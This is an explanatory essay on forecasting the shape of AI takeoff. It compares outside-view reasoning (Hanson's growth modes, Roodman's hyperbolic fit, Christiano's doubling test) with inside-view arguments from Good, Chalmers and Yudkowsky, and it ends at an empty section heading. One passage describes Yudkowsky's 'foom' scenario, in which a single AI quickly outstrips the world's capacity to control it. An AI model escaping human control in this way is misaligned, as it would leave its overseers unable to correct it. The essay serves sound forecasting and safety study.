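# Inside View or Outside View: What Should Drive Beliefs About the Shape of AI Takeoff

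## Takeoff shape, and the two ways of reasoning about it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the resulting change in the world. Some people expect AI to spread through the whole economy over years or decades, while others expect a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world in months or even days.

The shape of takeoff is a separate question from its date. Two forecasters can agree that human-level AI arrives in 2035 and still disagree about whether the next stretch of progress takes a weekend or fifteen years. "Shape" means how fast progress is during that stretch, whether it jumps, and whether it happens across the economy or inside one project. Shape does affect when the upheaval starts, however. If takeoff is gradual, AI systems weaker than a human expert will already be changing the economy before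 human-level AI exists. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff should therefore expect the upheaval to begin earlier, relative to the arrival of human-level AI, than someone who expects a sudden one.

### Speed, continuity and locality

People usually ask whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow", which runs several questions together.

Speed is how much calendar time the takeoff takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives these as the common usage.

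A takeoff is continuous if progress does not jump away from its earlier trend, meaning that it never rises far more steeply than that trend would have led anyone to expect. This differs from continuity in mathematics. As Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out, even the most violent takeoff can be drawn as a continuous curve by zooming in far enough. A takeoff that is continuous in the sense used here can still be frightening. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but skiing down would still be dangerous. In the model the essay discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years without a jump.

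Locality concerns whether AI capability rises mainly in one system or across many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects a hard takeoff, or "foom". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of these terms, describes this as a "single intelligence" whose competence quickly outstrips the world's capacity to control it. Yudkowsky first proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next, but he later suggested that a hard takeoff did not need it. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him publicly and at length on the subject, expects many AI systems, with none far ahead of the rest.

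These questions need separate answers because the answer to one doesn't settle the others. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sets out the main positions. In Yudkowsky's view, the world changes little before AI crosses a critical threshold, and then one project leaps ahead of everybody. In the view of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, the world has already changed a great deal by then, and no project leaps or gets far ahead. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has several scenarios in mind, falls in between. In his view, the world changes a lot beforehand and the technology doesn't jump suddenly, but one project still gets massively ahead, for instance by turning a small lead into a large one.

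### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that makes at least part of this measurable. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same applies to an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on for longer intervals.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times the world economy's current rate of about 3%, while one that doubles in a year grows by 100%. So a "slow" takeoff gives the world a few years of growth at around 19% as a warning before growth reaches 100%. Christiano expects the passage from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI to take years rather than decades, which is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, despite the label "slow". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports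 that Christiano still puts about a one-in-three chance on a fast takeoff.

Another problem with the label is that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sharp one, as the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues. In a smooth takeoff, people use AI to build better AI throughout, whereas a sharp takeoff probably means that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end.

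What would count as a precedent for failing the test? AI Impacts went through estimates of world output back to prehistory and looked for every time the economy had doubled in *n* years without first having doubled in 4*n* years or fewer. They found two cases:

- Between 4000 BC and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. Farming began around then. At the rate of growth just before, AI Impacts reckon, a doubling would have taken some 45,000 years.

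The three centuries after 1300 come close to counting as a fast takeoff, but an earlier medieval doubling means they don't qualify. On these figures, a fast takeoff would be the first in five thousand years, though not necessarily the first ever. It would be unwise to rely heavily on any estimate of world output in 4000 BC, however, and AI Impacts warns that the older records are sparse.

World output may also be the wrong thing to watch. A commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* says, without much confidence, that if AI arrives soon, improves mainly by rewriting its own software, and meets no deliberate slowdown, they would not expect huge growth in world output, such as 25% a year, until AI was already very superhuman. Factories, shops and hospitals take time to reorganise. A rise in AI ability that looked smooth to the people building it could then register as a fast takeoff on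 Christiano's test, because output had lagged behind. So when somebody claims that "the curve" will bend or jump, readers need to check whether they mean AI ability, revenue or world output.

### Three curves

Most of the disagreement about shape comes down to three kinds of curve. Write *Y* for whatever is growing and *t* for time.

**Exponential growth** follows

dY/dt = gY

where *g* is a constant growth rate. The time to double is ln 2 / *g*, however large *Y* has become. At 3% a year that is about 23 years, now and forever.

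**Hyperbolic growth** follows

dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with b > 0

Divide both sides by *Y* and the growth rate comes out as *aY*^*b*, which goes up as *Y* goes up. The bigger the thing is, the faster it grows in percentage terms. Solving the equation from a starting size *Y*₀ gives

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*abY*₀^*b*), when *Y* becomes infinite. A real economy must hit some limit before then, and the formula can only describe growth up to that limit.

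The number *b* determines how quickly the doubling times shrink. Doubling from size *Y* takes (1 − 2^(−b)) / (*abY*^*b*), and the following doubling, which starts from 2*Y*, takes 2^(−b) times as long. With *b* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The infinite series 1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … sums to 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, so the infinitely many remaining doublings together take about 3.4 times as long as the next one.

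If the next doubling takes 20 years, the ones after it take about 14, 10, 7 and 5 years, and the whole series ends after 68 years. Growth looks modest for the first few decades, but the tenth doubling starts about 65 years in and takes less than eleven months.

Such a curve easily passes Christiano's test. With *b* = 0.5, the four-year doubling starts four doublings before the one-year doubling starts, and ends about six years before it. A smooth hyperbola fails only if *b* is above 2, when each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. Growth can therefore be "slow" in Christiano's sense and still head for infinity, which the curve with *b* = 0.5 reaches only 3.4 years after the one-year doubling begins.

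In **a step**, *Y* follows its old trend until some moment and then jumps to *k* times that level. Forecasters often measure such a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. For an exponential trend growing at rate *g*, that is ln *k* / *g* years. If a measure that has been doubling every two years suddenly goes up eightfold, it has made three doublings at once, which is a six-year discontinuity.

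The curves are hard to tell apart in advance. Over one or two doublings, with noisy data, an exponential and a mild hyperbola look much the same, and a step may not show in the data until it happens. Recent data alone will therefore not settle the shape of takeoff. A forecaster also needs either the record of other cases or an account of what makes the curve go up.

### The curriculum committee

The names for these two ways of forecasting come from psychology, and from an embarrassing episode in Daniel Kahneman's career. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls putting together a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry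 of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, about other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from nothing. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could think of no group that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Asked how the present team compared, he said it was slightly below average.

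They carried on anyway. The book took eight more years, by which time Kahneman had left the team and the country, and nobody ever used it.

Everyone in that room first took the inside view, working forward from the plan, the chapters written so far and the time they had taken. Taking the outside view means treating the case as one member of a class and looking at what happened to the others. Kahneman retold the story in a 2007 lecture published as *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*. He was most struck that Fox knew all the facts about the other teams but didn't use them when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years.

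Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this story "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the method. He bases his case on the more general claim that the record of a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and can show that the inside forecast is far off. Psychologists have since run experiments on this kind of optimism in planning.

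The idea is older than the names. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. It called the corresponding habits of mind the internal and external approaches. Kahneman and Tversky argued that the internal approach goes wrong because people's intuitions do not add up the chances of separate problems properly. A building goes up on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other setbacks. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) called the habit of anchoring a forecast on plans and scenarios "the inside view".

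Kahneman and Tversky did not tell forecasters to throw the inside view away. They proposed a way of combining it with the class record. First choose a class and find its average outcome. Next make an intuitive estimate for the case in hand, and judge how well such estimates tend to predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Then pull the estimate back toward the average:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

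In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of that kind sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. It would be the average if the publisher's impressions were worthless (ρ = 0) and the publisher's own 12,000 if they were perfect (ρ = 1). How far a forecast should move from the average therefore depends on how well one's understanding of the particular case predicts the outcome, which is also a large part of what people dispute about AI.

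The formula needs a class average, but there may not be one. Kahneman and Tversky write in the same report that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar cases. Their examples are the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. In such problems the expert has only singular information. The arrival of machines that surpass human beings seems likely to be another of these problems.

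Still, they also point out that some of these problems can be solved by predicting a different quantity. The costs of developing two novel products may have nothing in common, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget can be compared. Similarly, there is no record of past AI takeoffs, but there is a record of how often technologies jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress, and of how often the growth of the world economy sped up. Such a record is useful only to the extent that its cases resemble the new one. A broad class provides plenty of data about things that may not resemble AI, and narrowing it to closer matches leaves almost no data.

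### What people mean by the outside view of takeoff

In Kahneman's story the right class was obvious: other teams writing curricula. In arguments about AI it is anything but, and the phrase "outside view" has come to cover a variety of things. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists several that he had met in conversation, among them forecasting from a class of similar events and simply extending a trend. *Inside/Outside View*, LessWrong's reference page on the two terms, likewise notes that the meaning has spread. Whether it ought to have is a dispute of its own. For takeoff, at least these are in play:

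- **Long-run economic growth.** The forecaster takes world output over centuries or millennia and extends the pattern. Hanson's account of the economy as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last, belongs here.
- **The usual course of technologies.** The forecaster asks how often any technology has leapt far above its own trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the finding that large leaps appear to be rare, and then looks for reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the range of a human mind) might be an exception.
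- **Trends in AI itself.** The forecaster extends measurements of the field's own progress. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls this first-order forecasting, to distinguish it from using past cases of other things as direct predictors. Its examples, from 2023 data by the research group Epoch AI, include a 4.2-fold yearly increase since 2010 in the computing power used for frontier models, and a 2.9-fold yearly increase in the size of training datasets.

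Outside-view methods can disagree about the shape of takeoff. World output has accelerated over the very long run, so someone who fits a hyperbola to it will predict explosive growth without any theory of AI. Someone who counts leaps in the history of technology will expect no leap. Extending the computing trend predicts steady exponential growth in the inputs to AI, but leaves open what those inputs will produce.

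Inside-view reasoning also leads to different conclusions. Yudkowsky reasons from what a self-improving system would be like and predicts a sudden, local takeoff. But Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff is largely causal too. He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than the finished version, so someone will build it first, and it will have nearly as large an effect. Davidson's three-year estimate also comes from a causal model. So neither method by itself implies a fast or slow takeoff.

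Forecasters have to choose whether to start from history or from a causal picture of future AI when predicting the shape of takeoff, and how far to let the other kind of evidence move them. If they start from history, they need to say which historical cases they are using and what they would have to learn about AI before setting those cases aside. Starting from a causal picture means explaining why their understanding of machines that don't yet exist deserves so much weight, when a group of experts on judgment failed to foresee that their own textbook would take another eight years.

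## The case for starting from the history of economic growth

Over thousands of years, the growth rate of the world economy has changed rarely but by enormous factors. Robin Hanson thinks the common forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century relies on too short a stretch of history. He treats the past changes in growth rate as a reference class. A forecaster can use how large they were and how long they took as a first guess about the next one, before working out what will cause it.

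### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted the sum of a few exponential curves, each with its own fixed doubling time, to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long. A fast-growing curve that starts very small makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtakes the slower ones and determines how fast the whole economy grows. The period it dominates is called a growth mode. The sum of four such curves matched the estimates with an average error of 1.8%.

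| What was growing | Start of the period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | about 57 times |

The dates for farmers and industry mark when each curve became the largest, so they come well after the first farms and factories.

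The first row tracks brain size rather than economic output. Fossils suggest that the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years. Hanson includes this row because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a big enough brain. The table leaves out one of his four curves, which doubles every 58 years and is the largest of the four from 1730 to 1903. Hanson found it hard to interpret and suspected that it only smoothed the transition from farming to industry.

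Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't start earlier is that a new growth mode cannot begin until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode then grows at its own speed inside the old economy for a long time before it shows up in total output. He suggests scientific journals as a possible example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

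### Extrapolating the series

Taken at face value, the table implies that if the next speed-up is as large as one of the earlier ones, the economy's doubling time will fall from 15 years, or about 780 weeks, to between 3 and 14 weeks. A speed-up as large as the one from brains to hunters gives about 5 weeks, the one from hunters to farmers gives 3, and the one from farmers to industry gives 14.

Hanson's own range is shorter, because he preferred a second model. Adding the curves together assumes that the old and new economies sit side by side without affecting each other. He replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for combining inputs:

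C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. With a larger *a*, the new mode replaces the old one and the switch is sharp, while with an *a* near 0, the modes complement each other and the switch is slow. Hanson's best fit put *a* at 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry. Because the switch to industry was so slow in this fit, he no longer needed the 58-year curve, and three modes fitted slightly better than four had before.

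If the switch is so slow that the economy is still partway between farming and industry, the 15-year doubling time blends the two, and industry's own doubling time is shorter. The fit puts it at 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. In this model the three earlier speed-ups are about 150, 250 and 140 times. Dividing 330 weeks by each gives Hanson's estimates of the next growth mode's doubling time, which run from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

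Hanson's best-known figure, a doubling time of a week to a month, appears in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. The article says that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times from today's 15-year doubling time, but that works out to three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years instead gives nine days to five and a half weeks, so the published range is probably based on a doubling time of about six years. His 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, had already said that the economy was still slowly approaching that doubling time.

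Since then it has moved the other way. In the model, the crossover from farming to industry comes in 2020, when growth should be the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. But the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. This slower growth is a reason to prefer the 3-to-14-week range to Hanson's own, though the difference hardly matters for the shape of takeoff.

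The missing 58-year curve matters much more. If it counts as a separate mode, the Industrial Revolution was two modest speed-ups, of about 15 times and 4 times, rather than one large one. Another speed-up of either size would bring the next doubling time down to only one year or four years. Hanson reported this in the 2000 paper, and it may explain the earlier forecast in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) of a doubling time between one month and four years. His idea of a fast mode hidden inside the old economy points to a similar speed. In 2000 he suggested computer hardware as a candidate, which was doubling every one to two years. If hardware plays the part that journals once did, the next economy will double every year or two, and people will have some time to react.

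### The takeoff that follows

Hanson forecasts a change in the growth rate without a jump in output. His blog post "Outside View of the Singularity" (2008), reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), summarizes this view and says the transition would take a few years at most. He infers this from earlier transitions, each of which took less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming took over in a few millennia, while the hunting economy had doubled about every 250,000 years. Industry took over in a few centuries, while the farming economy had doubled every 900 years. By the same rule, a switch from an economy that doubles every 15 years should take less than 15 years.

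In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson writes that if the next transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold. If the transition is as abrupt as the start of farming, this growth would happen faster.

This probably counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, but only narrowly. Suppose growth is 5% in the last ordinary year and 6% the next, then rises by a roughly constant factor each year to 15%, 39% and 100%. The economy grows by about 78% in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so it doesn't complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

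Hanson's largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was about locality. In the 2008 debate, he gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-built AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. He conceded that some very old innovations had a single winner, since the form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every other. Farming and industry were much less lopsided, which he attributed mainly to information leaking between competitors. He also thought that most innovation consists of small contributions from many people.

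The growth series contains nothing about AI, so Hanson needed a separate argument to connect the two. Improving one sector cannot speed up the whole economy much. Even radical nanotechnology, he wrote in 2008, would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was then under 10% of American output. Human labour is different, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work would speed growth up in several ways. Factories can make machine workers faster than families can raise human ones, the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, and a bigger computer industry improves computers faster still. The machines would not need to be cleverer than people. Hanson expected them to be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains.

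This second argument is causal, so Hanson's case is not purely an outside view, but his growth rate forecast does not depend on it. He told Yudkowsky that he meant his estimate to apply whatever the next big innovation turned out to be.

He was also tentative about it. Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence of exponentials didn't continue. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record the exchange, Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as it had at between a quarter and a half. In the abstract of the paper's December 2000 version, he had written only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. He defended using the series anyway on the grounds that there are few other concrete guides to such a transition, and that it would be "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see."

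### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see a single, steepening curve in much the same history, rather than separate modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year. But the hyperbola fit the earlier data remarkably well, and economists still had to explain why.

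The usual explanation is that people come up with ideas, which make it possible to support more people. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. A population twice as large finds twice as many ideas, and each person benefits from all of them. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993.

Let *P* be population and *A* the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and output is

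Y = A × P^α, with α between 0 and 1

Before modern times, population tended to grow until income per person was back at subsistence, a level *c*. Setting *Y*/*P* = *c* gives

P^(1−α) = A/c

so when technology grows by 1%, population grows by about 1/(1−α) per cent. If technology grows at a rate *kP*, in proportion to the number of people thinking, then

growth rate of P = kP/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent *b* of 1. Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years and found an exponent of 1.22 for the period up to 1960.

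*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) did the same for world output, with more careful statistics. David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, subtitled it "an outside view". He built random shocks into the growth process itself, so each run of the model gives a different possible history. Earlier curve-fitters had mostly drawn a smooth curve and added the errors afterwards. Roodman included the shocks in the process because an event like a plague has lasting effects on growth, since a smaller economy produces fewer ideas.

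Using estimates from 10,000 BC onward, Roodman found an exponent of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most of the historical estimates fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions. Run forward from 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69.

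Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out factors that matter at extreme growth rates. Firms take time to invest, people change how much they save, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When he let growth deplete natural resources in a related model, output soared and then crashed to zero. One interpretation he offers is that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could go sharply up or down.

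*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which David Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy as a plain-language version of his paper, stresses how extraordinary it is that the economy has grown faster, on average, the larger it has become. In this picture, the farming and industrial revolutions are ripples on a curve that was already rising. A takeoff that continued the curve would be over by the middle of the century, yet it would easily count as slow by Christiano's test. A smooth hyperbola starts to fail that test at an exponent of 2, and this curve's exponent is only 0.55.

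### How much history there is to go on

Hanson's series contains three speed-ups, the first of which compares the size of brains with the size of an economy. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution, it has a one-in-four chance of being the largest of the four and the same chance of being the smallest, so it has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the earlier three. Without the brains, two speed-ups remain, and the chance of falling outside their range rises to two in three. So even if Hanson is right about the pattern, the range of 3 to 14 weeks has only a 50% chance of being right.

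Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* calls it "a bit hard to swallow" that the next jump will match the earlier ones, since growth modes aren't imposed from outside. The same objection applies to Hanson's minimum-scale story, which explains why a new mode might appear at some point but not how much faster it should be.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted only a 22-fold rise. The plain sum did well, but the industrial mode was already well under way by 1900. A harder test is whether the method would have worked before the last transition began.

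A forecaster in 1700 with Hanson's figures for brains, hunters and farmers would have seen an economy doubling every 860 years, after two earlier speed-ups of about 150 and 270 times. Expecting another speed-up of similar size, the forecaster would have predicted a new economy that doubles every three to six years. The true figure was 15 years, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of roughly three to five. Extending the farming trend would have been wrong by a factor of 57. One case proves little, but Hanson's method does much better here than assuming that the growth rate will not change.

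The data are a worse problem. Nobody measured output in 5000 BC, so De Long estimated it from rough population figures and an assumed relation between how fast a population grew and how rich it was. For the two million years before farming, Hanson had two estimates from genetic work by John Hawks and colleagues. They said they could not reject exponential growth over the period, which is much weaker evidence than observing it. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admitted that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

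The researcher Ben Garfinkel's review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, centres on this point. He mainly examined the hyperbolic account and found little support for it. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but estimates for earlier times are too close to guesswork to show whether it had been accelerating all along. If he is right, the record contains only one well-documented acceleration, and both the steady modes and the smooth curve are largely fitted to guesses.

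Roodman checked how much his result depends on the ancient figures. He scaled the estimates down and then up, by a factor of nearly three for the oldest and hardly at all for recent ones. The exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median year of infinity between 2043 and 2050. This suggests the result would change little if the old figures were all too high or all too low, but the test doesn't cover the possibility that growth stayed flat for thousands of years and the estimates fill in a slope that was never there.

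In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that everyone agrees the data are noisy, so the aim is a simple model that still fits well, and that hardly anybody measures the fit. He complained that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had measured it systematically, and that Kremer was the only earlier author he had found who was explicit about his statistical model. He has a point, since anyone who looks for steps in a noisy series will usually find some. But no statistical method can recover information that the estimates never contained, so Garfinkel's doubts about the pre-industrial period still stand.

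### Steady growth since 1950

Growth has not accelerated for decades. This is not a serious problem for Hanson's account, because growth within a mode is steady. He pointed out in 2008 that output grew at a fairly even rate from 1950 to 2003. A hyperbola, however, wrongly predicts that growth would keep accelerating. In Roodman's fit, the estimates for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall progressively higher within their predicted ranges, but from 1960 on, each estimate falls lower within its range than the one before.

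A rough calculation shows how large the miss is. On a smooth hyperbola, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of the exponent and the current growth rate. A date of 2047, 28 years after 2019, implies that the economy was growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. Growth had actually averaged about 3.7% a year since 2000. Using 3.7% instead moves the date to the late 2060s, and it will keep moving later as long as growth doesn't pick up.

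The mechanism behind hyperbolic growth suggests why it stopped. New ideas made people richer, and for most of history greater wealth led to a larger population, which produced more ideas. But women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s, so extra output no longer produces many extra thinkers. Someone who expects hyperbolic growth to resume needs a reason to think it will do so again, and machines that can think are the obvious candidate.

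Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than the acceleration. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because the modeller assumes that some input, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, the economy typically either decays or grows ever faster. Population growth is the most natural source of a fixed rate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Roodman argues that without a good theory of why growth has been so steady, it is hard to rule out that the steadiness is a century-long pause in the acceleration.

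He also doesn't think it decisive that ideas are getting harder to find. His model includes a parameter for how much each advance helps or hinders the next, which is negative when advances hinder. In his worked example, the economy still tends toward runaway growth from a standstill unless the parameter is below −9, and American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3. But the example assumes that population keeps responding to output, a link that has weakened.

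More recent work has started to supply the missing theory. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) agrees that the usual explanations of steady growth work only if the benefits that spill over from one innovation to others happen to have exactly the right strength, which is implausible. He instead models an economy that introduces a constant number of new goods each year, and he explains the stability of measured growth by how the prices and quantities of those goods change afterwards. If his explanation works, steady growth is no longer a puzzle, and there is less reason to treat it as a pause.

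Other economists doubt that growth is even exponential, meaning that it continues at a steady percentage rate. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year. A gain of 2 a year is 2% growth when productivity is 100, but only 1% when it reaches 200. The evidence favoured the additive model even when they initially gave it low odds, and that model produced useful long-term forecasts while the exponential one did not.

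The additive account also has breaks. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly gain in productivity itself stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, three changes of pace in the period that Hanson's preferred model treats as one slow transition. Because this work concerns productivity, it doesn't directly contradict a fit to world output, but it would lead a forecaster to expect much tamer growth than either Hanson or Roodman does.

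When Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his data in 2000, its average error was 10%, against 1.8% for his four exponentials, and it reached infinity in 2004. However, some of the exponentials' advantage comes from having eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a simple hyperbola. Roodman also points out that a long enough series of ever-faster growth modes would itself end in a singularity, so the modes and the hyperbola differ mainly in whether the next acceleration comes abruptly. Two past transitions, one of them known only from reconstructed population figures, are not enough evidence to settle that.

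## The case for starting from what AI systems will be like

Hanson meant his growth forecast to hold whatever the next big innovation turned out to be. People who start from the systems themselves think this ignores the most useful thing anyone knows about AI takeoff. They argue that a machine that can design better machines differs from a plough or a steam engine in a way that should affect the speed of takeoff, and that a forecaster can try to work out how.

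### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, saying that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design an even better one. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

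The argument leaves out how large each improvement is. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one that scores 110. That one designs a machine that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, just as Good said, but none reaches 120.

The gains continue at full size only if a designer that is ten points better can design something that is also about ten points better. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this condition the "proportionality thesis". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the term in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and makes the size of these returns the central question about takeoff.

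Good's argument also leaves out timing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it as a series of steps: human-level AI will arrive, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and AI far beyond that will come soon after that. He added the condition that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents these steps. For his purposes, "soon after" could mean within decades. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still expect a takeoff that Bostrom would call slow.

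A related argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, does give a timetable. He credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In that version, computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, and so on, so infinitely many would fit within four years. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 1. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop it somewhere, though probably far above human ability.

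### When to rely on causal reasoning

Yudkowsky explained when he would trust this kind of reasoning in "The Weak Inside View", a 2008 blog post that Hanson and Yudkowsky included in their debate book. He divided forecasting problems into three kinds:

- Sometimes people can predict every part precisely, and can then calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. Engineers could plot the path of the first Moon rocket before anyone launched it.
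- Sometimes there are many past cases with similar causes, and people tend to be too optimistic about the new one. The outside view works better here, as it would have for Kahneman's textbook.
- Sometimes the thing is new and the causes underneath have changed. People who try the outside view then end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. Yudkowsky recommends picturing the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, on points where the support is lopsided.

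He considers AI takeoff new in this sense. His main example is a change in who designs computer chips. If minds running a million times faster than human ones took over the work, he is confident that progress would speed up, since the old pace depended on how fast humans think. But he would not predict that the doubling time would halve, or even that growth would still be exponential.

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a break in history is the first molecule that copied itself. For billions of years before that, stars formed and burned out without passing anything on to later stars. Once copying began, some copies had errors, and the ones that copied themselves better became more common. No earlier trend would have led anyone to expect this. But Yudkowsky admits that he wouldn't have guessed it either without hindsight, so the example shows an outside view failing but doesn't show an inside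 view doing any better. He also couldn't think of a historical case where trend-fitting and the weak inside view gave conflicting predictions, which would have allowed a comparison of their records.

Another difficulty is that such loose reasoning reasonably supports the conclusion that progress would speed up, but not any particular shape of takeoff. Progress would speed up if the economy doubled every month, and also if a single machine outgrew the rest of the world over a weekend. To choose between these outcomes, a forecaster has to say more about how AI systems would improve, and each added detail makes the inside view less weak.

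### Speed, copying and access to code

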